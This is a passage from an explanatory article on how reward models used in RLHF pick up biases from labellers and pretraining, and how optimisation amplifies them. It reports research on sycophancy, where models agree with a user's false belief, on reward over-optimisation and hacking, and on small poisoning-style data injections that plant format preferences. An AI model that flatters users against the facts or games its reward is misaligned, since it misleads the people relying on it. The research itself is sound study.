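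Under this reward, a good answer in plain prose scores lower than a poor answer full of headings. The good answer scores 0.2 higher for quality but 0.8 lower for formatting, so its total is 0.6 lower, even though none of the labellers favoured formatting. A bias in the reward therefore does not prove that the labellers had that bias.

Real datasets are rarely this extreme, because in some pairs the better answer is the plain one. The reward model learns from those pairs which feature matters, so if they are rare, a small number of labels can have a large effect.

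### A few hundred pairs can be enough

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, measured how small that number can be. They started with UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses scored by GPT-4 rather than people, and deleted every sample containing the format they wanted to study. Then they added pairs of responses that differed only in that format, always marking the formatted version as the winner, and trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model. They ran separate experiments for bold text and lists. The table shows how often the model scored the formatted version higher in 200 test pairs, with ties counted as half.

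| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Bold text scored higher | List scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

At 0.7%, the added pairs numbered only a few hundred, but they were an unusually clean signal. The two responses in each pair differed only in formatting, the formatted one always won, and nothing in the rest of the data contradicted this. The experiment shows that a reward model can learn a leaning from very few examples if no others oppose it. Ordinary labels are noisier and often contradict each other, so a reward model would not necessarily absorb the taste of any 0.7% of labellers.

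Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in data that had not been tampered with. They examined an open reward model trained on 700,000 preference pairs, in which 2.4% of the preferred responses and 1.7% of the rejected ones contained bold text. The model scored the bold version higher in 95.5% of test pairs. Emojis appeared in 0.49% of the preferred responses and 0.61% of the rejected ones, and the model scored the version with emojis higher only 15% of the time.

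These win rates show the direction of a bias but not its strength. A reward model that perfectly reproduced a 60:40 preference would still score the favoured format higher in 100% of such pairs, because the two responses in each pair differ only in format.

### Reward models compared with people

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* directly compares reward models with people. The researchers had a language model rewrite responses to exaggerate one of five traits: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy or vagueness. They then had it rewrite the result without the trait, so that both versions in each pair had been rewritten. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per trait, and four open reward models scored the same pairs.

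The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs, where random guessing would give about 50%. Some disagreement is unavoidable, since a majority of three is a noisy measure of what people prefer. The rate varied a lot by trait. People and reward models both favored structured responses and disagreed on only about 15% of those pairs. On jargon and vagueness they disagreed more than half the time, which is worse than random guessing. For sycophancy, the reward models chose the flattering version slightly less often than people did, but often on different pairs, so they still disagreed with the majority 40.6% of the time.

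Across the five traits, the average correlation between having more of the trait and being preferred was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. To look for the source of this difference, the researchers examined 2,500 comparisons from the reward models' training data. When only one response was structured, it had won 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, it had won 54.4%. But in pairs rewritten so that only the jargon differed, people tended to prefer the response with less of it. One possible explanation is that the winning responses in the training data were better in other ways and happened to use more technical words, which would be an example of the credit problem. Jargon may also have been easier to notice, and to dislike, in the rewritten pairs.

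Developers can also overcorrect a bias in the labels and give the reward the opposite bias. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics, using a correct answer of ordinary length, a wordy correct answer and an incorrect answer. The oldest model often scored the wordy correct answer above the incorrect one, although it did no better than chance when both were of ordinary length. The developers of several newer models had curated the training data to remove the preference for length that researchers usually find in labellers. These models scored wordy answers lower instead, and so ranked the incorrect answer first more often.

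All five models also gave lower scores to answers that expressed doubt. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before a correct answer, accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. The models scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated plainly than when it was hedged. Labellers in HH-RLHF showed the same leaning against expressions of uncertainty, but the experiment did not trace the models' penalty back to any labels.

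### Accidents of how the data were collected

A reward model can also pick up facts about how researchers assembled a dataset. To find out what reward models store, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained the same model with 1 billion parameters 25 times on different subsets of PRISM, and did the same for the English part of Community Alignment. Each pair was in the training data 20 times and absent 5 times. They defined memorisation as

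M = (average probability of the right choice when the pair was in training) − (average probability when it was not)

When a pair has a high M, the reward model gets it right only after being given the answer. The researchers then looked for features of the responses, and of the people who judged them, that predicted a high M.

In PRISM, the most important feature of this kind was which of 21 language models had written the response. People liked some of these models better than others, and the reward models learned to recognise their style. The reward models then did badly on unseen pairs in which a usually unpopular language model had given the better answer. Fein and colleagues found a weaker form of the same effect in their five reward models. The correlation between a response's reward and its similarity in wording to a given language model averaged about 0.1, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for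 some language models.

In Community Alignment, a single language model had written all the candidates, so its style could not serve as a clue. The reward models memorised the individual choices of labellers who had at most finished secondary school, without learning a rule that would predict those choices. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference between these labellers and the others in their command of English or the topics they discussed. Nearly all of them had joined in a second round of recruitment, which the dataset's developers had designed to bring in people with less education.

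On unseen pairs, the reward models relied on simple cues, favouring the longer response and the one that complied with the request. They got the exceptions right only by memorising them, including cases where the labeller had preferred a one-word answer. They also memorised pairs with a clear winner more than close ones. The Bradley–Terry loss keeps falling as the model widens the reward difference on a pair it already ranks correctly, so clear cases offer an easy way to reduce it. In PRISM this result comes partly from the training objective, which used the size of each person's preference, but it also appeared in Community Alignment.

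The sycophancy features explained little. When people had chosen a response that accepted the user's framing without question, the reward models were worse at predicting that choice on unseen pairs. Models that had learned a general rule favouring such responses should have predicted those choices easily. This is some evidence that reward models don't readily turn labellers' liking for agreement into a rule, but it comes from small models, and the analysis finds associations rather than causes. A smaller set of runs with a larger model led to the same conclusions.

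### What one reward does with disagreement

Labellers differ in income, temperament and beliefs, but the reward model scores responses without this information. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call anything that affects the labels but is missing from the reward model's input "hidden context". They imagine a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for students with low incomes. For the other users, learning about the grant may determine whether they can afford college.

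In an invented example with 100 students, 80 each lose 1 point of benefit if the answer mentions the grant, and the 20 poorer students each gain 20. Mentioning it is better overall, with an average benefit of 3.2 points. But each student can only choose one answer or the other, and 80% choose the one without the grant. The reward therefore favours leaving it out by ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. The labels would be the same whether the poorer students gained 2 points or 2,000.

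Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. The two rankings agree when hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every response, but they differ when some responses matter far more to some people than to others, as the grant does. The researchers also warn that giving more weight to strong feelings could let the people with the most extreme preferences decide.

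With more than two candidate responses, the reward does not simply follow the majority either. If labellers compare every pair equally often, it ranks responses by their average chance of beating the others. This is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that gives candidates points for their position on each ballot. Suppose the candidates are a response that agrees with the user, a gentle correction and a blunt one, and that labellers rank them as follows:

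| Share of labellers | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Agreement | Gentle correction | Blunt correction |
| 40% | Gentle correction | Blunt correction | Agreement |

Agreement beats each correction 60% of the time, so its average is 60%. The gentle correction beats agreement only 40% of the time but always beats the blunt one, so its average is 70% and it gets the highest reward. Without the blunt correction, which everyone considers worse than the gentle one, agreement would have had the highest reward. Whether the majority's preferred response gets the highest reward can therefore depend on which other responses the developers show the labellers.

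The Borda count also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues note. If the 60% falsely ranked the gentle correction last, its average would drop to 40% and agreement would win.

The HH-RLHF data contain a real case of hidden context, because labellers chose the more helpful response in one part and the more harmless response in the other. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each part and on both together, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 52.4% of these prompts, compared with 3.7% for the model trained on harmlessness and 25.1% for the combined model. The combined model was also somewhat worse than the helpfulness model at predicting which answers people found helpful (68.2% against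 72.6%), so mixing the labels produced a compromise that neither set of instructions asked for.

### How often agreeing with an error earns more

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* also measures the reward gap for sycophancy. The researchers took factual questions from public test sets and added pressure from the user. In some prompts the user suggests a wrong answer but admits being unsure, and in others the user challenges an answer the model has already given. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 responses when instructed to support the user's position and 64 when instructed to put accuracy first. Three open reward models, with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, scored all 128. The researchers chose reward models trained on comparisons made by people rather than by AI.

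The agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts and the corrections did on the rest, so these rewards favoured the truth more often than not. The share favouring agreement was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. A reward model that could not distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, and had no bias towards agreement, would be expected to favour agreement on about half the prompts. The result could therefore come from an inability to identify the correct answer as easily as from a bias towards agreement.

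Having the responses written to instruction balanced the comparison, but it limits what the test can show. The gap that matters for training is an average over what the base model would write without those instructions. If the model hardly ever agrees with a particular error, a large gap on that prompt has little effect. The instructions also changed more than the position each response took. Agreeing responses were not allowed to admit that the user might be wrong, which probably made them sound more confident, and the researchers acknowledge that some of the gap may reflect style. They also did not control for length. One of their sample prompts contains no error to correct, because the user only guesses that the model's favourite colour is blue.

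To control for lack of knowledge, Fein and colleagues kept only questions that each reward model answered correctly when the user made no suggestion. They then added a right or wrong suggestion from the user and recorded how often the reward model scored the suggested answer highest.

| Reward model | Sided with a wrong suggestion | Sided with a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 63% | 60% |
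| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |

Since the reward models had got these questions right, the first column should be close to zero. Instead, a suggestion from the user was enough to make the best model rank a wrong answer first in about a quarter of cases, and the two worst models in more than half. In these cases, agreeing with the user conflicts with being correct, and an independent standard settles which answer is better, yet the models often prefer the answer that agrees. The differences between the models matter just as much, because a leaning shared by all labellers would not by itself explain why one reward model makes this error more than twice as often as another.

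The questions all had checkable answers, so the results may not carry over to personal or moral advice, where people seem to like agreement more. Fein and colleagues also did not test whether the models learned this behaviour from labels. They tried to remove it by deleting the direction in the models' internal representation that corresponded to agreement with the user. They could not make the models favour wrong suggestions less without making them worse in some other way, such as favouring right suggestions less. This would be expected if the models had learned to reward agreement and correctness together, from data in which the two usually coincided.

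## Values the reward model brings from pretraining

Two developers can train reward models on the same labels and get rewards that favour different values. A reward model starts from a language model that has already learned to predict words from a large amount of text. This earlier stage, called pretraining, can influence the reward in ways that training on the labels does not remove.

### How a single label spreads

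Suppose, as in the credit problem, that the reward is a weighted sum of the language model's features, r(x, y) = u · h(x, y), where h(x, y) is the list of features and u is the list of weights. Texts with similar meanings tend to have similar features. Before the reward model is trained on preference labels, the weights are arbitrary and the scores mean little, but h already determines which responses' scores will rise or fall together during training.

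Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, work out the effect of one label. If a labeller prefers y_w to y_l, a single training step changes the reward of some other response y′ to some other prompt x′ by approximately

Δr(x′, y′) = η · g · [h(x′, y′) · (h(x, y_w) − h(x, y_l))]

where η is the size of the training step and g is larger when the reward model had the pair in the wrong order. The term in square brackets is positive when y′ resembles the winner more than the loser. Suppose a labeller prefers a polite answer to a rude one, and the bracket comes to 0.3 for "love" and 0.1 for "freedom" in one language model, but the reverse in another. The same label then raises "love" three times as much as "freedom" in the first reward model and a third as much in the second, although the labeller expressed no view on either.

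The derivation assumes that h stays fixed, but developers usually train the whole model. Razin and colleagues trained the whole model in their experiments, and the results still fitted the theory. Reward models trained to prefer four sentences of agreement to four of disagreement also ranked reworded versions correctly every time. The DPO reward, which depends more on the exact words, ranked only about 2% of the reworded pairs correctly. A reward model has to generalise like this to be useful, but it relies on the language model's associations to do so.

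These associations matter even when the pretraining text comes from a single source. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five copies of a language model at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of text. They then trained reward models from each copy on the same preference data. Models of the same size were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs were each used to pick the best of 16 new responses, their choices differed more than half the time. The preference data had left many rankings undetermined, and random differences in pretraining helped determine them.

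### Scoring every word in the vocabulary

Reward models can disagree without favouring different values. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) looked for differences in values by having ten public reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies include word fragments and bits of code, and contain about 128,000 tokens for models built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma 2.

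Of two reward models from the same developer, the one built on Gemma gave its highest score to "LOVE" and the one built on Llama gave its highest to "freedom". The base model helped predict how similarly any two of the ten reward models ranked the tokens, but the evidence was weak once Christian and colleagues allowed for the models' positions on RewardBench, a public leaderboard for reward models. The three highest-placed models in the sample were all built on Gemma, so the effects of base model and leaderboard position were hard to separate.

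The reward models also tended to score common words higher than rare ones. Christian and colleagues suspect that this carries over from pretraining, which teaches a model which words are likely. But labellers may like familiar words too, so this pattern is weaker evidence of pretraining's influence than the difference between Llama and Gemma.

The follow-up study, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested that difference with 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. It used a psychology dictionary that separates "agency" words about individual goals, such as "freedom", "success" and "ability", from "communion" words about relationships, such as "love", "family" and "friendship".

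Of the ten reward models, six were built on Llama and four on Gemma. When the question was about the best thing, the Llama group ranked agency words higher than the Gemma group, and the Gemma group ranked communion words higher. The differences reversed when the question was about the worst thing, so a general tendency to score certain words higher regardless of the question cannot explain them. The effect sizes (Cohen's d) were 0.40 to 0.43, meaning the group averages differed by about four tenths of a standard deviation. If both groups' values followed bell curves, a value drawn at random from the higher group would exceed one from the lower group about 61% of the time.

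The top of the ranking matters most, because training pushes a language model towards responses with high rewards. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens for the Gemma group included five communion words and no agency words. Even the Llama group had more communion words than agency words in its top ten, with averages of 3.67 and 2.33.

A second dictionary, of moral terms, gave less consistent results. When the question was about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher than Gemma-based models did, while Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the result for care clearly reversed when the question was about the worst thing. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same group ranked the words higher on both questions, which looks more like a preference for the words than a judgement of their worth.

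### The reward hidden between two language models

The ten reward models also differed in developer, size and training data, any of which might have caused the split, so the researchers looked for it in the language models themselves. They compared the probabilities that Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B gave to 82 agency and communion nouns as answers. The same pattern appeared in both the instruction-tuned and pretrained versions, so the difference existed before either company had trained its model on preference data.

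To compare whole vocabularies, they used the same log ratio of probabilities that serves as the reward in DPO. It can compare any two language models, π₁ and π₂, even if neither came from the other, and so defines an implicit reward

r₁→₂(x, y) = β · log(π₂(y|x)/π₁(y|x)) + c(x)

If training worked perfectly, this reward would turn model 1 into model 2. A response scores well if model 2 is more likely to give it than model 1 is. The term c(x) is the same for every response.

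The raw formula exaggerates differences between answers that both models would almost never give. Suppose the probability of "Freedom" is 0.1 in model 1 and 0.4 in model 2, and the probability of a meaningless fragment is 10⁻¹² in model 1 and 10⁻⁶ in model 2. With β = 1 and the shared term left out, "Freedom" scores 1.39 and the fragment scores 13.8. The researchers corrected this by multiplying each log ratio by the average of the two probabilities. "Freedom" then scores 0.35 and the fragment scores 0.000007. They tested the correction by training a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, and the corrected score identified all ten.

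With Gemma 2 2B as model 1 and Llama 3.2 3B as model 2, "Freedom" came first out of 85,517 shared tokens and "Love" came second to last, just above a formatting mark. When the researchers repeated the comparison for 21 pairs of Llama and Gemma models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in every pair. The gap generally grew with model size, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of small models. Not every high score reflects a value, since "That" and "Un" came second and third in the first comparison.

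### Same labels, different starting points

In the most direct test, the researchers trained their own reward models in pairs, one from the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.2 3B and one from that of Gemma 2 2B, with identical data and settings within each pair. They trained one pair on about 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork dataset and others on 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from the Unified Feedback dataset.

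In the Skywork runs, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the first measurement, after 1,000 training steps. It narrowed over the next few thousand steps as the two models moved towards each other, then stabilised without closing. The Gemma-based model's scores rose for agency words such as "choice" and fell for communion words such as "neighbors", while the Llama-based model's scores rose for "families" and fell for "accuracy".

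Mitigating the gap between Llama and Gemma took roughly 100,000 or more comparisons, and the source of the comparisons made little difference. Large developers can collect that many, but smaller projects often cannot. The figure is only a rough guide, because it rests on a few training runs and on low-rank adaptation, a method that leaves the original weights in place and trains a small set of additions. Training all the weights might remove more of the inherited difference, or remove it sooner.

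The first of two exceptions was a reward model built on Qwen, a language model from Alibaba, which favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based one. Its gap with the others did not narrow during training on Skywork and remained after about 100,000 comparisons from Unified Feedback. The second was a pair of public reward models that another group trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. These still showed a large gap between Llama and Gemma. Their developers used a method designed to preserve the language model's ability to write text. The method may also preserve the language model's leanings, but no experiment has separated its effect from other differences.

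These experiments could understate the influence of pretraining because they measure only differences between base models. If Llama and Gemma share a leaning, the comparison will not reveal it, however strongly it affects both reward models.

A more serious limitation is that almost all the evidence comes from one-word answers. People rarely ask a chatbot to name the greatest thing ever, and a reward model that ranks "freedom" above "love" will not necessarily prefer individualistic advice about a marriage. Christian and colleagues found similar patterns when they searched for high-scoring answers of several tokens, but this evidence is preliminary. The reward models they trained had only 2 or 3 billion parameters, and they did not train language models on the resulting rewards to see whether the difference appeared in the answers users see.

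### What preference training changes afterwards

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, did follow language models through preference training. They gave the models short scenes in which someone asks for an opinion on, say, a cake that the speaker privately rates at one star out of five. The model chose among eight replies, such as "not amazing". The researchers then fitted a formula that psychologists had developed for human politeness, in which the value of a reply is

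U = ω_inf · U_inf + ω_soc · U_soc + ω_pre · U_pre

U_inf measures how well the reply conveys the true opinion, U_soc measures how good it makes the listener feel, and U_pre measures how clearly it presents the speaker as striking a particular balance between honesty and kindness. The weights ω show how a model trades off these aims.

One study tested eight combinations of two language models (Qwen and Llama, with 7 to 8 billion parameters), two preference datasets and two training methods. The largest changes came in the first quarter of training. Models trained on HH-RLHF, which humans labeled, gave more weight to the listener's feelings than models trained on UltraFeedback, which AI labeled. But Qwen gave more weight to information than Llama throughout training, and the two did not converge.

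This resembles the result for reward models, but the cause may be different. Half the runs used PPO with one shared reward model, so a difference that persisted there must have come from the language models being trained, which can affect the outcome directly through their starting point and the KL penalty. Both language models had also been through their developers' instruction training, so pretraining may not explain all of the difference.

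That intermediate stage can change a model's values a great deal. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tracked the positions models took on 550 questions about topics such as immigration and abortion. When they fine-tuned a small Llama model to imitate answers from real chatbot conversations, the average probability of a neutral answer about immigration rose by 0.38, mostly within the first tenth of training. Fine-tuning the same model on a different set of answers instead made it more supportive of immigration. Preference training on UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF then changed the models' positions much less, although in a few cases the shift on climate change reached 0.2 or more.

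Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to the comparisons, because the chosen and rejected answers usually expressed similar values and differed in style. When they created pairs whose answers took opposite sides, DPO raised the probability of supporting immigration by 0.53. PPO still had almost no effect at their standard setting, but had more when they reduced the KL penalty. The labels in ordinary datasets may therefore have less influence than earlier training partly because so few pairs contain answers that express different values.

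Some evidence suggests that the same pattern holds in much larger models. A team at Google DeepMind applied only supervised fine-tuning to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, and found that they behaved much like the finished products on a range of safety tests. The team warns that this may not hold for other model families. People's preferences may still have influenced the results, since fine-tuning examples, which labellers sometimes write, can also carry them.

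### Whether these leanings are human too

People wrote most of the text used in pretraining, so its leanings are human in one sense. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, classified samples from the training data of three open models. Most documents were politically neutral, but in the pretraining data left-leaning ones were 1.7 to 2.6 times as common as right-leaning ones. Across eight policy issues, the positions in the data correlated strongly with those the models took (r = 0.88), and most models already showed a strong correlation before any fine-tuning. This is consistent with the documents having caused the models' positions, but a correlation over eight issues cannot prove that they did.

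People who write online are not a cross-section of the public, and developers decide which of their writing to include. What people write can also differ from what they would choose when comparing two answers. Pretraining also does not simply copy human tendencies. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tested language models for 32 biases known from human psychology, such as the framing effect. They swapped the fine-tuning data between two models and found that the pattern of biases depended more on the pretrained model than on the fine-tuning data. After its original fine-tuning, one of the two models, OLMo, had shown some biases in the opposite direction to people's.

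A leaning from pretraining is not a human preference prior in the sense used here, even if some labellers share it. A developer who blames the labellers for such a leaning may hire a new group and see little change. The developer could instead start from another base model, change the pretraining data, or collect many more comparisons in which the responses differ on the value in question.

To find out whether a reward model's leaning comes from pretraining or from the labellers, a developer can train reward models from two different base models on the same labels. Any differences between them cannot come from the labellers. The developer can then train the same base model on labels from two groups of people, which rules out pretraining as the cause of any differences. Neither comparison will reveal a leaning that all the labellers and base models share. To detect that, the developer would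 need labels or text chosen to go against it.

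## How training against the reward enlarges a leaning

A leaning in the reward reaches users only after developers train a language model to score well on that reward. This training uses only the scores, so it works the same way whether the leaning came from the labellers or from pretraining. The result depends on the size of the leaning, how hard the developers optimise, and how often the base model already shows the favoured trait.

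### The condition for a trait to grow

The exact solution π* multiplies the base model's probability for each response by exp(r(x, y)/β), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* derives from this how the frequency of any trait changes. Let t(x, y) be 1 if a response has the trait and 0 if it does not, write w for the factor exp(r(x, y)/β), and let E_ref be the average over the base model's responses to prompt x. The rescaling constant Z(x) is then E_ref[w], and the share of the trained model's responses that have the trait is

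E_π*[t] = E_ref[t · w] / Z(x)

Subtracting the base model's share, E_ref[t], gives

E_π*[t] − E_ref[t] = (E_ref[t · w] − E_ref[t] · E_ref[w]) / Z(x) = Cov_ref(t, w) / Z(x)

The numerator is a covariance and Z(x) is always positive, so a trait becomes more common exactly when it is positively correlated with exp(reward/β) among the base model's responses. This is the paper's Theorem 1, and its proof does not depend on the trait being sycophancy. The paper uses β for the strength of optimisation, which is 1/β here.

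In this example, the user states a false belief. The base model agrees 30% of the time, and labellers prefer agreement to correction by 60 to 40, which gives a reward gap of 0.405. For simplicity, every agreeing response scores 0.405 and every correction scores 0. With β = 1, w is 1.5 for agreement and 1 for correction, so Z is 0.3 × 1.5 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.15. The covariance between agreement and w is 0.45 − 0.3 × 1.15 = 0.105. Dividing by 1.15 gives 0.091, so agreement rises from 30% to 39%.

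With β = 0.2, w for agreement is 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, and agreement rises to 76%. With β = 0.1 it reaches 96%.

A simpler rule holds for light training, where β is large and w is close to 1 + r/β. The change in the trait's frequency is then roughly

p(1 − p) · (reward gap) / β

where p is the base model's rate of showing the trait. In the example this comes to 0.085/β. It predicts 38.5% agreement at β = 1, close to the exact 39.1%, but an impossible 115% at β = 0.1. Theorem 2 keeps only the direction: if the trait is positively correlated with the reward itself, on average over a set of prompts, then the trait grows on that set whenever β is above some threshold. The reward gap, which depends on how labellers judge mixed pairs, is therefore enough to predict which way light training will push. Under heavier training it can mislead.

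### Confident models and rare high rewards

For a trait that a response either has or lacks, the covariance in Theorem 1 can be split into parts:

change = p(1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z(x)

Here m₁ is the average of w among responses with the trait, and m₀ is the average among those without it. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.21 when the base model agrees 30% of the time, but about 0.0001 when it agrees once in 10,000 responses. A model that gives the correct answer a very high probability produces hardly any sycophantic responses for training to reinforce. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* concludes that such confidence effectively eliminates the amplification.

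This holds under strong optimisation only if the model is very confident. In the table, the reward gap stays at 0.405 while the base model's rate of agreement varies.

| Agreement before training | After, β = 1 | After, β = 0.2 | After, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 39% | 76% | 96% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 7% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 0.015% | 0.08% | 0.6% |

At β = 0.1, the exact solution raises even a 1% rate of agreement with the false belief to 37%. Real training may raise it much less, because the algorithm can only reinforce responses that the model writes during training, and the model will not often write one that has a 1% chance.

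The example gives all agreeing responses the same reward. If rewards vary within a group, a few extreme scores can determine the result, because the exponential gives them so much weight. Suppose that 1% of the corrections are so well put that they score 2, while the rest still score 0. The average correction then scores 0.02, so agreeing responses still score 0.385 higher on average. At β = 1, agreement rises from 30% to 38%, consistent with that higher average. At β = 0.2, however, an excellent correction has a weight of e¹⁰, about 22,000, compared with 7.6 for an agreeing response, and agreement falls to 1.4%.

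The opposite can also happen, with light training reducing sycophancy and strong training increasing it. A developer who tests only a lightly trained model would not anticipate the increase. The paper plots the scores of 128 responses to each of three prompts, and they are skewed to different degrees, so extreme scores could matter in practice as well as in theory.

### Choosing the best of N responses

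Developers can also use a reward model without any further training. In best-of-N, the language model writes N responses to a prompt and the system returns the one with the highest reward. Let U(y) be the share of the base model's responses whose reward is no higher than that of y. Theorem 3 gives the change in a trait's frequency as

N · Cov_ref(t, U^(N−1))

The procedure returns a response N · U^(N−1) times as often as the base model would write it. With N = 10, a response at the top of the ranking becomes ten times as common, and one in the middle becomes about fifty times rarer. The formula describes the procedure exactly if there are no ties, whereas training only approaches the ideal π*.

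In the running example, suppose small differences break the ties but every agreeing response still outscores every correction. The system then returns a correction only if all N responses are corrections, which happens with probability 0.7^N. Agreement rises to 51% with two responses, 76% with four and 96% with nine. Picking the best of four has the same effect here as training with β = 0.2.

The two methods give different results when the preference is weaker. If labellers had favoured agreement by only 51 to 49, training with β = 0.2 would raise agreement from 30% to 34%. Best-of-four would still raise it to 76%, because it depends only on the order of the rewards, however small the gaps between them. A faint leaning can have this large an effect under best-of-N only if it consistently decides the order. In practice, responses also differ in quality, so the rewards of the two groups overlap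 and the effect is much smaller.

### A test on factual questions

The researchers tested the prediction on the factual questions for which they had measured reward gaps. They divided the prompts into those where agreeing responses had the higher average reward and those where corrections did. They then applied best-of-N with the same reward model to a different language model, which had only been through supervised fine-tuning.

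As N grew, the share of prompts with a sycophantic answer rose where the reward gap favoured agreement and fell where it favoured correction. The gap therefore predicted the direction of change, even though the researchers had measured it on responses that other models were instructed to write. Because the same reward model sorted the prompts and selected the answers, the test provides little evidence about whether a different reward would behave the same way. It does show that optimising one reward can make a model more sycophantic on some questions and less so on others.

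They also compared the fine-tuned model with a public version of it trained further with PPO, which was more sycophantic over the full set of prompts. This agrees with the general worry but is a weak test of the theory. The measured rewards favoured correction on most prompts, so the overall rise must have come from larger changes on the remaining prompts, extreme scores of the kind described above, or a PPO reward that differed from the measured ones, and the comparison does not show which.

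The theory also leaves out much of what happens in real training. It assumes that the reward model is fitted to unlimited data and that training reaches the exact optimum. It also assumes that a model can change its answer to one prompt without affecting its answers to others. Real models generalise, so a reward for agreeing on matters of taste might also make a model more agreeable about facts. Finally, the theory keeps the reward fixed, while developers sometimes collect new labels and refit it. The formulas are best read as showing the direction in which training pushes, and the percentages as an indication of how strong the push can be.

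### When the learned reward and true quality part

Training can also make a model worse by its labellers' own standards. The reward model only estimates what they prefer, and strong optimisation finds responses for which the estimate is too high. The learned reward then keeps rising while true quality levels off or falls, which researchers call over-optimisation.

The classic measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements needed, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project in place of human labellers. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 comparisons. The researchers fitted smaller reward models to 90,000 of them, optimised language models against the smaller models, and checked the results with the gold model.

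The gold score first rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fitted the curves well:

best-of-N: R(d) = d(a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b · log d)

R is the gain in gold score, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. Under best-of-N, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using values of N up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

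Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. The KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. It limited how far the model moved from its starting point but did not improve responses at a given distance. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be sensitive to their training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning moves much further from the starting model than best-of-N for the same improvement, so a KL divergence that is harmless under one method may not be harmless under the other.

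Optimising an imperfect reward does not always reduce quality. Gao and colleagues show that if the learned reward equals true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, part of the optimisation is wasted on the noise, but quality still rises. If the noise and quality have equal variances, quality would rise by half as much as the reward. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward that is too high by the same amount for every response. It still ranks all the responses correctly, so optimising it does no harm. The paper also cites an analysis in which quality can improve throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on which behaviours the errors favour.

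A leaning is the harmful kind of error because it always favours the same trait. In the toy reward q + b · t, when b is larger than the quality lost by agreeing with a false belief, each step towards agreement raises the reward and lowers quality.

Ordinary checks may miss such an error. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a prompt with three possible responses. The base model writes each of the first two 49% of the time, and the reward ranks these two correctly. The base model writes the third only 2% of the time, and this response is the worst but has the highest reward. Someone who checked the reward on a few dozen typical responses would probably find that it tracked quality, but strong optimisation would settle on the third response.

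*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports over-optimisation in DPO and similar methods, which have no separate reward model. Gao's formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods when GPT-4's verdicts stand in for true quality. Smaller models, and models held closer to their starting point, relied more heavily on simple features such as length. Correcting for length did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), refitting the reward model to fresh human feedback slows over-optimisation, but each round brings a smaller gain.

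How much optimisation a reward can support depends on the number of comparisons behind it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model a response's true reward as a draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. They prove that the gain over the base model cannot exceed

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

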